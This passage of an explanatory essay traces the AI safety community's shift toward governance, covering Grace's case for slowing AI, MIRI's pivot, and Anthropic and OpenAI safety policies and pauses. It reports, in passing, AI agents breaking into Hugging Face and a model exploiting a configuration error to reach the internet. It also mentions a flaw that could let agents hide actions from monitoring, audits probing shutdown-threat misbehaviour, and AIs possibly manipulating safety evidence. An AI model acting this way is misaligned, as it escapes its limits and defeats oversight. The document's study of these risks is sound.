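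Neither good nor bad behaviour in today's systems settles the dispute. Yudkowsky expected many problems to appear only at high levels of ability, and he guessed that about half the problems of aligning a superintelligence would still be to come once systems could deceive their developers. Good behaviour in weaker systems therefore did little to reassure him, which makes his view hard to test before it is too late. Bad behaviour counts against current methods, but it also gives researchers real failures to study, which the theorists of Friendly AI did not have.

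### Something for a regulator to count

Deep learning also weakened the old case against regulation, which had relied partly on Yudkowsky's forecast of a lone hacker with a cheap computer. OpenAI needed about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train GPT-3. A machine at the threshold Hibbard had proposed in 2003, 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, would have taken about ten years to do it, and finishing in a month required a machine roughly 120 times as fast. Hibbard's rule would therefore have applied to the project without any definition of intelligence, and an inspector would only have had to find a very large cluster of chips.

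Yudkowsky's own expectations had shifted with the technology. In 2021 he described a scenario for AGI in which there were only a few organisations to watch at the outset. DeepMind would build it first, a government or a company such as Anthropic would follow within a year or so, and Facebook's researchers and home hobbyists would come later.

The list of developers able to build dangerous AI would not stay short by itself, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after one developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to. Developers also help each other catch up. He described a scale of disclosure, from a private result to an announcement, a paper, the code and finally the trained model, with each step leaving less time before AGI. Releasing the model matters most for a regulator. Training is expensive but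 running a copy is far cheaper, so a rule about large training runs doesn't stop people who download or steal a finished system. Yudkowsky thought that if 150 employees knew how a system worked, the secret would get out, and he wanted companies to let researchers earn promotion for unpublished work.

Suppose a dangerous AI takes 10,000 chips to train this year, and better algorithms halve that number every year. A law that limits the size of clusters would have to lower its limit to about 300 chips within five years, and to about 10 within ten years, to stop people from training the same AI. Inspectors would then have to look for individuals like Yudkowsky's hacker again.

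## What did the turn to governance after 2022 consist of?

In 2022 a few people in the AI safety community began asking publicly why hardly anyone was calling for a limit on large training runs. Such a limit would work for some years even if better algorithms eventually made it ineffective.

### The case for holding back

In August 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten was popular in the community, asked his readers to imagine that oil companies and environmentalists belonged to the same "fossil fuel community". Exxon would work on fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace would work on fossil fuel safety, and they would all go to the same parties. He pointed out that AI safety worked like this, with two of its biggest teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies trying to make AI more powerful (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022).

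Alexander then described how safety people might legally copy environmental activists. They could be colder to friends who took jobs advancing AI, or campaign for regulation. They would not need to trust governments to regulate wisely, since European rules on genetically modified crops and American rules on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries.

He also explained why most of the community did neither. Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, summarised his reasons when she answered him that December:

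1. Safety campaigners would mostly slow down the United States and the more careful companies, so somebody more reckless would win the race.
2. Avoiding a race by agreement would mean coordinating the whole world, including large countries that are hard to talk to.
3. Campaigning for slower progress would betray AI researchers, whose friendship helped to ensure that the companies took safety seriously.

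People began citing Alexander as an authority against slowing AI, and he asked them to stop. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, he wrote that he was "not against it" and had only been explaining the state of the discussion. Every few weeks, he said, somebody published an essay calling for slower AI progress without any specifics, everybody agreed, and nothing happened. Grace remembered people rejecting the idea and then avoiding the subject. Alexander and Grace knew different parts of a large community, but neither remembered much work on how to slow AI.

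AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* gave another reason for the reluctance. Safety researchers and the people building AI both thought humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI was the best tool for creating it. They disagreed mainly about how hard alignment would be. Most environmentalists have less in common with oil companies, because they do not think the future should run on fossil fuels.

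### Grace's reply

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained of a double standard. She wrote that people had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, but when that failed, they thought it delusional to try to stop others from building a dangerous one. They had worked harder on alignment because it was difficult, but had given up on slowing AI for the same reason, without much thought.

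She began with the arms race. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to spend 1 unit of wealth on weapons, and a player with more weapons than its rival takes the rival's 10 units. Building is always the better choice. If the rival builds, a player loses 1 unit by building and 10 by not building. If the rival does not build, a player gains 9 units by building.

She then added a chance that building destroys everything, in which case both players lose their 10 units. If that chance is 50%, a player that builds alone loses 1 unit on average, so it should hold back as long as its rival does. But if the rival builds, the player loses 6 units on average by building too and 10 by holding back, so it should build. The same calculation gives the best choice for any other chance of disaster.

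| Chance that building destroys everyone | Best choice if the rival builds | Best choice if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| Between 45% and 90% | Build | Hold back |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace made up the payoffs, and she noted that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the expense of building an AI. If that loss is 1,000 units instead of 10, building alone becomes a bad bet once the chance of disaster passes about 0.9%. The 90% threshold doesn't change, because in this game a rival that builds has already put everybody in danger and a second builder adds no risk.

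With these numbers, a player that puts the risk between 1% and 90% wants to hold back if it can be sure that its rival will too. In the interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 7%. So the argument holds without Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom, but only if rivals can check on one another. It also fails, as any ban would, if one player is an optimist, such as a government that puts the risk at 0.1%.

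Grace also made a more complicated model, in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival ignores safety, and a player who concentrates on safety gives up any chance of finishing first. That player should still choose safety, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival's AI. This result depends on the rival using the work, and her friends doubted that it would. She thought her models were probably not very good, but that people who favoured racing were relying on worse ones in their heads.

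Alexander himself came to question talk of technological races. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* observed that no American policy on cars aims to win a "car race" against China. In a later essay, which Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarised, he argued that the United States had about ten times China's computing power and that safety rules added at most 1 to 2% to the cost of training. A 2% increase in cost would reduce a tenfold lead to about 9.8 times. This is a good answer to people who oppose modest safety rules because of China, but it does not apply to a halt, which would set back the country that obeyed it by far more than 2%.

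Grace argued that coordination need not involve a world government or even a treaty. She pointed out that almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows it is a bad idea, and hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would look strange. She thought many people would likewise avoid AI research if they came to see it as dangerous, and that countries with similar interests might separately pass similar laws. She also objected to asking only what "we" should do, when "we" meant Americans or the safety community. If China was the only reason the United States would not slow down, for example, China could propose that both countries slow down.

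Sand is an easy case because nobody profits from eating it, but AI is profitable long before it becomes dangerous, and each improvement earns money for whoever develops it. Grace had a better reply to this objection, a list of valuable technologies that people had slowed or avoided, including nuclear power, human cloning and the genetic engineering of human embryos. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies, though no treaty required it to. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people worldwide every year.

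These cases show that countries often hold back useful technologies without coordinating. They are weaker evidence that countries could hold back AI, since most of them concern a single product or procedure that inspectors can easily recognise. They also don't show that restraint can be complete, which Grace didn't claim. She thought that even one extra year might be valuable, because some of the world's eight billion people might do something useful with it, and because public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic.

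Grace quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes on relations with AI companies. He expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to convince AI researchers that safety people were their enemies. Grace accepted that AI researchers might retaliate, but she refused to call the campaign a betrayal, because many of them thought AI might kill everyone and she did not think they had a right to endanger the world. She added that people outside the safety community could campaign without betraying anybody.

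Grace also addressed the old worry that regulators were too ignorant to regulate AI. She argued that speeding up a particular thing requires understanding it, but that ignorant rules slow things down every day. Yudkowsky had said in 2001 that no legislator could write a law that made an AI friendly. Grace's argument is compatible with his claim, because rules can slow AI development without making AI friendly. But clumsy rules may also slow safety research, and an industry that finds them burdensome can move to another country.

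She left some objections unanswered. Going faster now might make progress smoother, because there would be no stock of unused computers that someone could use to leap ahead. Safety research might also be most productive just before dangerous AI arrives, in which case any delay should come then. She said she knew of no decisive analysis of either point and thought both could go either way.

### From letters to the Senate

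OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, three weeks before Grace's essay. By April 2023, according to *Is It Time for a Pause?* (2023), the view that AI progress should slow down was much more mainstream than six months earlier. The post favoured a pause after GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, because researchers finally had systems powerful enough for useful alignment experiments. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that waiting would not make friendliness any easier, but researchers could now use the time to experiment on the new systems.

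In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The institute's 2017 principles had only asked developers to cooperate. No leading laboratory announced that it would stop.

Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later, he wrote in TIME that governments should shut down large training runs indefinitely and worldwide, and should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce the shutdown. The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week, according to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, and reporters asked about it at a White House briefing.

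In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not have to agree on what to do about the risk, which helps to explain how both company heads and people who wanted to close the companies' laboratories could sign. The statement is therefore good evidence that the danger had become respectable to talk about, but not that regulation had support.

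In December Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and three other senators invited sixteen people, including MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to a forum on "doomsday scenarios". Schumer began by asking each for their "p(doom)", the community's slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. MIRI wrote that at the start of the year it would not have predicted such interest.

### MIRI changes its priorities

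MIRI explained its own change of direction in January 2024. After two years of looking for a better plan, it now had three objectives:

1. **Policy.** It would try to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users.
2. **Communications.** It would explain the danger to a wide audience, mainly to help with the policy objective.
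3. **Research.** It would go on funding some alignment research, along with research to support the other two.

If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the computing controls and legal procedures that would let them shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

The institute said it had changed course because it had less hope that anybody would find a technical solution in time and more hope of persuading the public and governments. It thought that the obstacles to an international agreement were obvious, and that until recently they had seemed worse than the obstacles to solving alignment. It still considered policy "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan even less likely to. In 2008 Yudkowsky had favoured a small team over a treaty. The institute now favoured a treaty, largely because the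 team's prospects had fallen so far.

MIRI had weaker evidence that governments might act than that its own research had failed. Its evidence about governments consisted of a widely read article, some well-informed questions from senators, and surprisingly sensible reactions from people who had never heard the argument before. Voters also worry about climate change and nuclear war, and governments have dealt with neither. MIRI accepted that policymakers might not be ready for a halt, but argued that early work would be useful if a smaller AI disaster alarmed them later.

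MIRI published its staff's disagreements in footnotes. Lisa Thiergart, who managed its research programme, objected to the overall choice. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term, and that government science advisers, regulators and managers at AI companies would respond better to technical evidence than to philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She expected that over the next one to three years, influencing the companies and building a consensus among researchers would achieve more than pursuing laws. She also wanted MIRI to work on safety standards, including what regulators should measure and how.

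Soares and Yudkowsky were more pessimistic about research than their colleagues. They believed that humanity should not attempt alignment until it had made people cleverer, for example by copying human minds into computers. Yudkowsky had rejected enhancement years earlier, mainly because he thought it would take too long, but a worldwide halt would provide the time. Soares also thought enhancement would make the halt easier to end, since officials would struggle to judge when AI research had become safe but could more easily judge whether a method of enhancing people worked.

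Outsiders asked whether MIRI should depend so heavily on the claim that alignment is hard. One commenter feared that if alignment research seemed to make progress in the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, people would stop believing MIRI about anything. A defender of the strategy replied that MIRI should say what it thinks and accept the consequences of being wrong, but admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they expected researchers to solve alignment in time. Another reader wondered whether people MIRI had hired for technical ability could do political work.

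### "Shut it down"

A few months later, MIRI (2024) set out a communications strategy aimed at persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI feared that politicians would turn any ordinary bill into a useless compromise, and thought they would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that superintelligence would kill everybody, including their own children.

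Several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, but it declined. It argued that other organisations were already making deals and building coalitions, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something milder in public. It also thought that audiences recognise manipulation, and that only the full message would lead to measures as drastic as those it wanted. MIRI accepted that people might ignore it or stop inviting it to meetings for a while.

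It left protests and grassroots campaigns to others. It also decided not to build demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour, because it thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the abilities it feared most, it would be too late. This fits its theory, but it gives sceptical officials little to consider besides an argument.

MIRI's technical governance team did something closer to what Thiergart had wanted. She and Peter Barnett were its first two members. The team worked on the technical parts of regulation. It examined the weaknesses of companies' voluntary safety policies, answered requests for comment from official bodies, and studied whether anybody could monitor the computing used for advanced AI. In 2024 and 2025 its researchers joined the working groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. For early 2026 they planned an eight-week fellowship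 for new researchers, with a stipend of $1,200 a week (yams, Barnett and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing*).

MIRI's work in Washington was more limited, partly because American law restricts lobbying by charities. One of its staff gave this explanation when a forum user, Roko (2024), asked what the institute was doing, and added that MIRI had spent much of the year building its new teams.

The main product of the communications plan was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The book became a New York Times bestseller and was endorsed by people as different as the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* reported that some members of Congress said the book had influenced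 their thinking. That autumn, Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and a colleague spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how to verify an agreement on AI. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact and had no evidence yet that it had changed a law.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in *Asterisk Magazine*, complained that its authors had reached the same conclusions about trained networks as they had about the hand-written programs they imagined in 2008. She thought the change of method might make AI safer, because today's systems learn from human writing, which contains human values. In the discussion of MIRI's fundraiser, an employee replied that the method had never been central to the argument. The employee said the argument depended on how capable a system was and whether anybody could specify its goals, and that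 training made goals harder to specify. After 2022, then, MIRI kept its account of the danger but replaced its remedy.

MIRI has since added a news service, AI StopWatch. In October 2026 MIRI updated a memo of statements made since 2017 by Chinese officials and prominent figures about their willingness to cooperate on AI governance. These statements are relevant to the fear that China would ignore any agreement, though a government can offer to talk without being ready to accept inspectors.

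### How far did the community move?

MIRI's accounts allow a comparison over a decade. Some of the figures are its own forecasts.

| Year | MIRI's spending | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About $1 million | Mathematical foundations of alignment |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | New methods of building AI that people could align |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Looking for a new plan |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (forecast) | Hiring for communications and governance |
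| 2025 | $7.1 million (forecast) | The book, policymakers and technical governance |
| 2026 | $8 million (forecast) | Expanding the same work |

The institute's turn to governance mostly changed how it used its money, since it expected to spend little more in 2026 than it had in 2020. Its 2026 budget gave about $3.2 million to outreach, which it had cut in 2013 to concentrate on mathematics. Another $2.3 million was for research, which now included most of its governance work, and the rest was for running the organisation. About seven people worked full-time on communications at the end of 2025.

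At the end of 2024, MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund policy work (MIRI, 2024). Its first fundraiser in six years raised about $3.4 million, including matching funds, which was a little over half its target but more than any earlier fundraiser had raised (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026). Further large donations then helped MIRI roughly triple its reserves.

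The rest of the community is harder to measure. The best survey evidence concerns AI researchers in general and dates from before the turn. In 2022 Grace asked authors at two leading conferences about alignment, repeating questions from an earlier survey. The share who placed it in the top category for importance had risen from 5% to 20%, and for the value of working on it now, from 1% to 8%. Only about 15% of the people she contacted replied, and those already worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. Still, the change suggests that more researchers were taking the problem seriously before ChatGPT made it a public subject.

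Other evidence also suggests a shift towards governance. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest meetings, held its second workshop on technical AI governance in 2026. Some alignment researchers thought the shift had gone too far. One reader of MIRI's announcement worried about an increasing push towards policy and wanted more people to look for original approaches to alignment. But there is no head count to compare with the few dozen governance specialists of 2018, and MIRI isn't representative because it changed more sharply than most.

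### Converts and newcomers

The community's public position moved partly because some of its members changed their minds. The clearest example is Yudkowsky, who had once advised people to evade AI regulations. He still did not trust legislatures, but he had lost confidence in the alternatives and, according to his colleagues, had found that ordinary people took the danger more seriously than he expected.

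Others changed only what they said in public. MIRI believed that many people had worried about extinction for years but discussed it only with one another, and in its communications strategy it asked them to talk to their friends and families. In 2023 these people lost one reason for staying silent. Wei Dai did not need to change his mind either, because he had argued for delaying AI a decade earlier.

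Many of the most influential voices of 2023 were new to the argument about strategy. MIRI thought the public warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who had made deep learning work, were pivotal. Neither had taken part in the plan to build a Friendly AI first. Gabriel Alfour became alarmed after using GPT-3, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, and met Connor Leahy through an open-source AI group. They founded Conjecture, a safety company, in 2022, and Alfour also advises ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on AI policy.

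The newcomers also helped to change the minds of people who had long worked on AI safety. MIRI's leaders said that the reactions of scientists, senators and the general public had surprised them and were a reason for their new strategy. The institute had rarely made the argument to anyone outside its usual technical audience.

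## Do the AI companies now follow the same plan?

While MIRI was asking governments to halt the most advanced AI research, companies that took the danger seriously were leading that research. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that wanted AGI to benefit everybody. Anthropic's founding team had led the training of GPT-3, and one founder, Dario Amodei, had advised Open Philanthropy on AI risk in 2015. Anthropic's case for building powerful AI started from the same belief as Yudkowsky's in 2001, that somebody would build it anyway.

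### Why careful people should build the largest models

In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company expected AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade. It might have preferred the change to take centuries, but thought it had to prepare for what it expected. It concluded that people who cared about safety should work with "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, for four reasons:

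1. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so nobody can study them in weaker ones.
2. Some safety methods need a capable model. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model helps to train itself by judging answers against written principles.
3. Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the convincing evidence will have to come from large models.

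Anthropic added that researchers who study a model's internal workings need more access than a customer gets, so a safety organisation has to build its own models. OpenAI had similarly written in its 2018 Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge" because advocacy alone would be insufficient. It later reported in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from its most capable models.

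These are good reasons for giving safety researchers access to the largest models, but weaker reasons for starting another company to compete with the existing ones, since a government could instead require every developer to give independent researchers access to its models. Anthropic admitted that research meant to improve safety might speed up a dangerous technology. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

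A critic later complained to effective altruists that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that it would release only second-best models, but that the company had then released models it described as advancing the frontier. The 2023 document contains no such promise, only an aim to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new abilities.

### From winning the race to setting an example

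| | The early plan | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to build | Somebody careless will do it otherwise | Much the same |
| Evidence of safety | People understand the design | People train the system, test it and study its internals |
| Place in the race | First | Near the front, among several rivals |
| Money | Donations | Customers and investors |
| Protection from other people's AI | One AI restrains the rest | Rivals copy good practice, and society builds defences |
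| Attitude to government | Mostly an obstacle | Support for some regulation |

Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and competition pushes other companies to adopt them. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, this is different from building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, and a company can do it from second place. Amodei gave recruitment as an example. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

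In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of AI depends on the choices of those who build and govern it, so people should not think of building it as rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. But a careful builder controls only its own choices and adds one more powerful AI to the world.

Suppose three companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none does is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 73%. A careful fourth company with a 5% risk lowers this to 69% if the others carry on as before. To offset its own risk, it must bring each rival's risk down to about 8.4%, and further if it also speeds up the race. Mowshowitz makes this kind of objection to Anthropic. He thinks it makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that the best practices are still woefully inadequate.

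There is some evidence that Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, influenced others. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. However, this is Anthropic's own account of its success, and the company cannot tell how much would have happened anyway.

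Anthropic also wants more than voluntary practice. It has written that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and then judge those arguments. In 2003, Hibbard similarly wanted designers to prove to a government that their designs were safe.

### What happened to the promises

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, matched levels of ability with the safeguards they would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed itself to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

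1. It could not tell when a model had crossed a line. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
2. Governments had moved slowly, and politicians had come to care more about competitiveness.
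3. One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. The research organisation RAND described the strictest level of security against theft, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute's plan in 2012, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones, but that it was responsible for giving the impression that its commitments were binding. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next levels within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect.

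Karnofsky thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to slow down like this while other companies continued. He did not think a pause would persuade the others to follow, because the evidence of danger was still ambiguous and people would think Anthropic was crying wolf. But he accepted that a pause might one day be the best way to raise the alarm. He also credited the old policy with making many departments work together to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

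The old policy was meant to help solve the problem Karnofsky described. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments. If the evidence stays ambiguous until it is too late, a company that waits for agreement before stopping may never stop.

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make a strong case for their own safety, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no firm promise for the situation that worried the first singularitarians, in which a reckless rival is close behind, though it says it would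 strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

The first of these promises resembles the behaviour of the leading team in the 2013 race model, which took only as much care over safety as its lead allowed. In the model, the race led to this behaviour, whereas Anthropic has adopted it as a policy and will judge for itself how large its lead is.

OpenAI may also have dropped its best-known promise. Its Charter committed the company to stop competing with a safer project that was close to building AGI, typically one with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive left this commitment out of the company's new list of principles (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*), and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the promise's status is unclear. Altman promised in the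 same post to be open about when and why the principles changed, but did not mention this change. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company had also removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit business.

Altman replaced the old commitment with a prediction about cooperation. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he gave no condition that anyone could check. He also said that no laboratory could ensure a good future alone and that he wanted as many people as possible to have powerful AI, which is almost the opposite of the Sysop.

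Both companies did pause in 2026. During a test in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It resumed on 1 October after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

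Later that month Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but Redwood and METR had not verified this.

Anthropic followed on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, until January. It moved technical staff to safety work in the meantime. Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no particular danger had prompted it. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next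 AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its shares rose on the news.

These pauses weaken the claim that no company can stop while its rivals carry on. But they were short, and a company that can survive a delay of six weeks might not survive the years of delay that Karnofsky thought the old policy could require. OpenAI also paused after incidents it could see, and Yudkowsky did not expect a superintelligence to give that kind of warning.

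### Asking AI to solve alignment

The companies also differ from MIRI in how they hope to solve alignment. MIRI wanted people to solve it before anyone built a powerful AI, while the companies hope that AI systems will do much of the work. In 2023 Anthropic compared supervising advanced AI to a novice trying to spot a chess grandmaster's bad moves. It expected that people would be unable to give advanced models enough reliable feedback, and thought the only solution was to have AI systems help supervise one another. Karnofsky had suggested in 2012 that people might use weaker AI tools to make later ones safer.

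By 2026 this was ordinary practice. That January, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the best available measure of alignment was an automated audit. In the audit, one AI gets a scenario, such as a model that will soon be shut down unless it harms someone, and tries to make the model under test misbehave. Another AI judges the result. Leike reported that after some simple changes to training, one type of misbehaviour had fallen to essentially zero, starting with the model Sonnet 4.5. In September, OpenAI used a similar method for security. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from their test environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

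The audits can miss problems in situations they don't cover. Days after Leike's post, Scott Alexander wrote about AI agents that had been told they were lobsters and seemed to be plotting on a social network for AIs. He could not tell whether they were playing a role or their training had failed in unfamiliar surroundings. Wei Dai thought it was evidence that the companies' methods did not carry over even to a predictable change.

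In 2023 Anthropic thought that only interpretability might distinguish a safe model from one clever enough to pretend to be safe on very hard tests, and that even this would be very difficult. The problem grows when the models also do the research. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic warned that AI systems might one day produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and that developers should then consider the possibility that the AIs had manipulated it.

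Using AI for research also speeds up the work that makes AI dangerous. Suppose that at the present pace alignment would take ten years and a dangerous AI would arrive in four. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, alignment takes two years and the dangerous AI arrives in less than ten months. The dangerous AI still comes first, so the plan works only if AI helps safety research more than other research, or if developers assign it mainly to safety. OpenAI made the general point when it wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase. In November 2026, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained AI for research on future models.

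### Racing to solve it or racing to build it

In late 2025, Dai listed habits he thought alignment researchers had inherited from Yudkowsky and should drop. One was making "Plan A" a race to build a Friendly AI before somebody built an unfriendly one. He also complained that AI companies were taking on philosophical problems with almost no professional philosophers, and compared them to a company building a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists.

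One alignment researcher strongly disagreed, saying people needed to race to build a Friendly AI and could try to ban unfriendly AI at the same time. Another participant replied that even if a friendly AI has to come first, building it need not be the main plan. They thought OpenAI had made the same mistake when it drifted from ensuring that AGI benefits humanity to insisting on building AGI itself.

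The researcher answered that OpenAI was racing to build a superintelligence with methods that could not align it, whereas the researcher wanted alignment solved as fast as possible, no matter who solved it first. They called their own race cooperative and OpenAI's adversarial, and noted that they had signed a Future of Life Institute statement on superintelligence and OpenAI had not. The critic accepted this about the researcher's own work but not about early MIRI, which had kept its research secret, trusted nobody else to build a superintelligence and planned to finish with a pivotal act. Andrew Critch had complained in 2022 that two copies of MIRI would not even cooperate with each other.

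The distinction is useful because a published alignment method helps every developer, while a lead in building AI helps only the leader. It also separates two kinds of work within the companies. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it published its safety research but generally did not publish its work on making models more capable. By the researcher's standard, the safety research is cooperative and the work on capabilities is part of a race.

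The charge that OpenAI's mission drifted needs some qualification, because its 2018 Charter already said the company would try to build AGI directly. The Charter also said OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so.

### Is there anything to win?

Each argument for staying at the front assumes that a lead matters. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten when GPT-4 was current, doubted that it usually does. He pointed out that Edison's success with electricity did not make his descendants emperors, and that every developed country now has electric light. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind has a slightly worse version.

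The exception was a hard takeoff, but Alexander thought the winner of that race would probably lose control of the AI too, because nobody would have time to correct it between one level of ability and the next. If he was right, racing is unnecessary in a slower takeoff and suicidal in a hard one, unless somebody has already solved alignment.

Intermediate cases are possible. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI research by AIs doubles the rate of progress. In its example, developers normally use three times as much computing each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate fits two years' progress into one, for a gain of 81 times. Suppose one company is six months ahead, which at the ordinary rate is a factor of 3. If only the leader speeds up, after a year it is 27 times ahead, and its rival needs eighteen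 months at the old rate to reach the same point. If the rival also speeds up when it reaches the level at which the leader did, it stays six months behind, but the gap is then a factor of 9.

A lead like that might decide a war or a market, but it would not end the competition immediately, and rivals could still copy or steal the leader's work. So far, a company has been able to release second and still succeed. Anthropic held back its first model in 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and four years later Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion. People still did most of the research in those years, so they may be a poor guide to the next few. But if short leads continue to matter little, careful companies would lose little by pausing for a while, which would weaken Anthropic's argument against pausing alone.

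## Does governance buy time for alignment, or is it the solution?

Even if careful companies could pause for a while, the pause would have to last long enough to be useful. People who want to slow AI disagree about what it should achieve. Some want a year or more for researchers to finish the technical work before development continues. Others want governments to prevent superintelligence for decades. Others doubt that solving alignment would be enough to protect people, and some critics think a pause would make a disaster more likely.

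### Time for the researchers

In November 2022, a month before Grace's essay on slowing AI, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. Until a few months earlier, they had encouraged nearly every technical person they met to work on alignment. They now thought 40 to 60% of alignment researchers should work on delaying dangerous AI, up from about 20% at the time. They expected AGI in 5 to 15 years and did not think existing methods would align it.

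Their main argument was that a delay gives everyone in the field more time, including the best researchers, who they thought might be 50 to 100 times as productive as the median. Suppose that 297 alignment researchers each produce one unit of progress a year and three exceptional ones each produce 100, for a total of 597. A median researcher who delays dangerous AI by 15 hours then does as much good as they would in a year of their own research.

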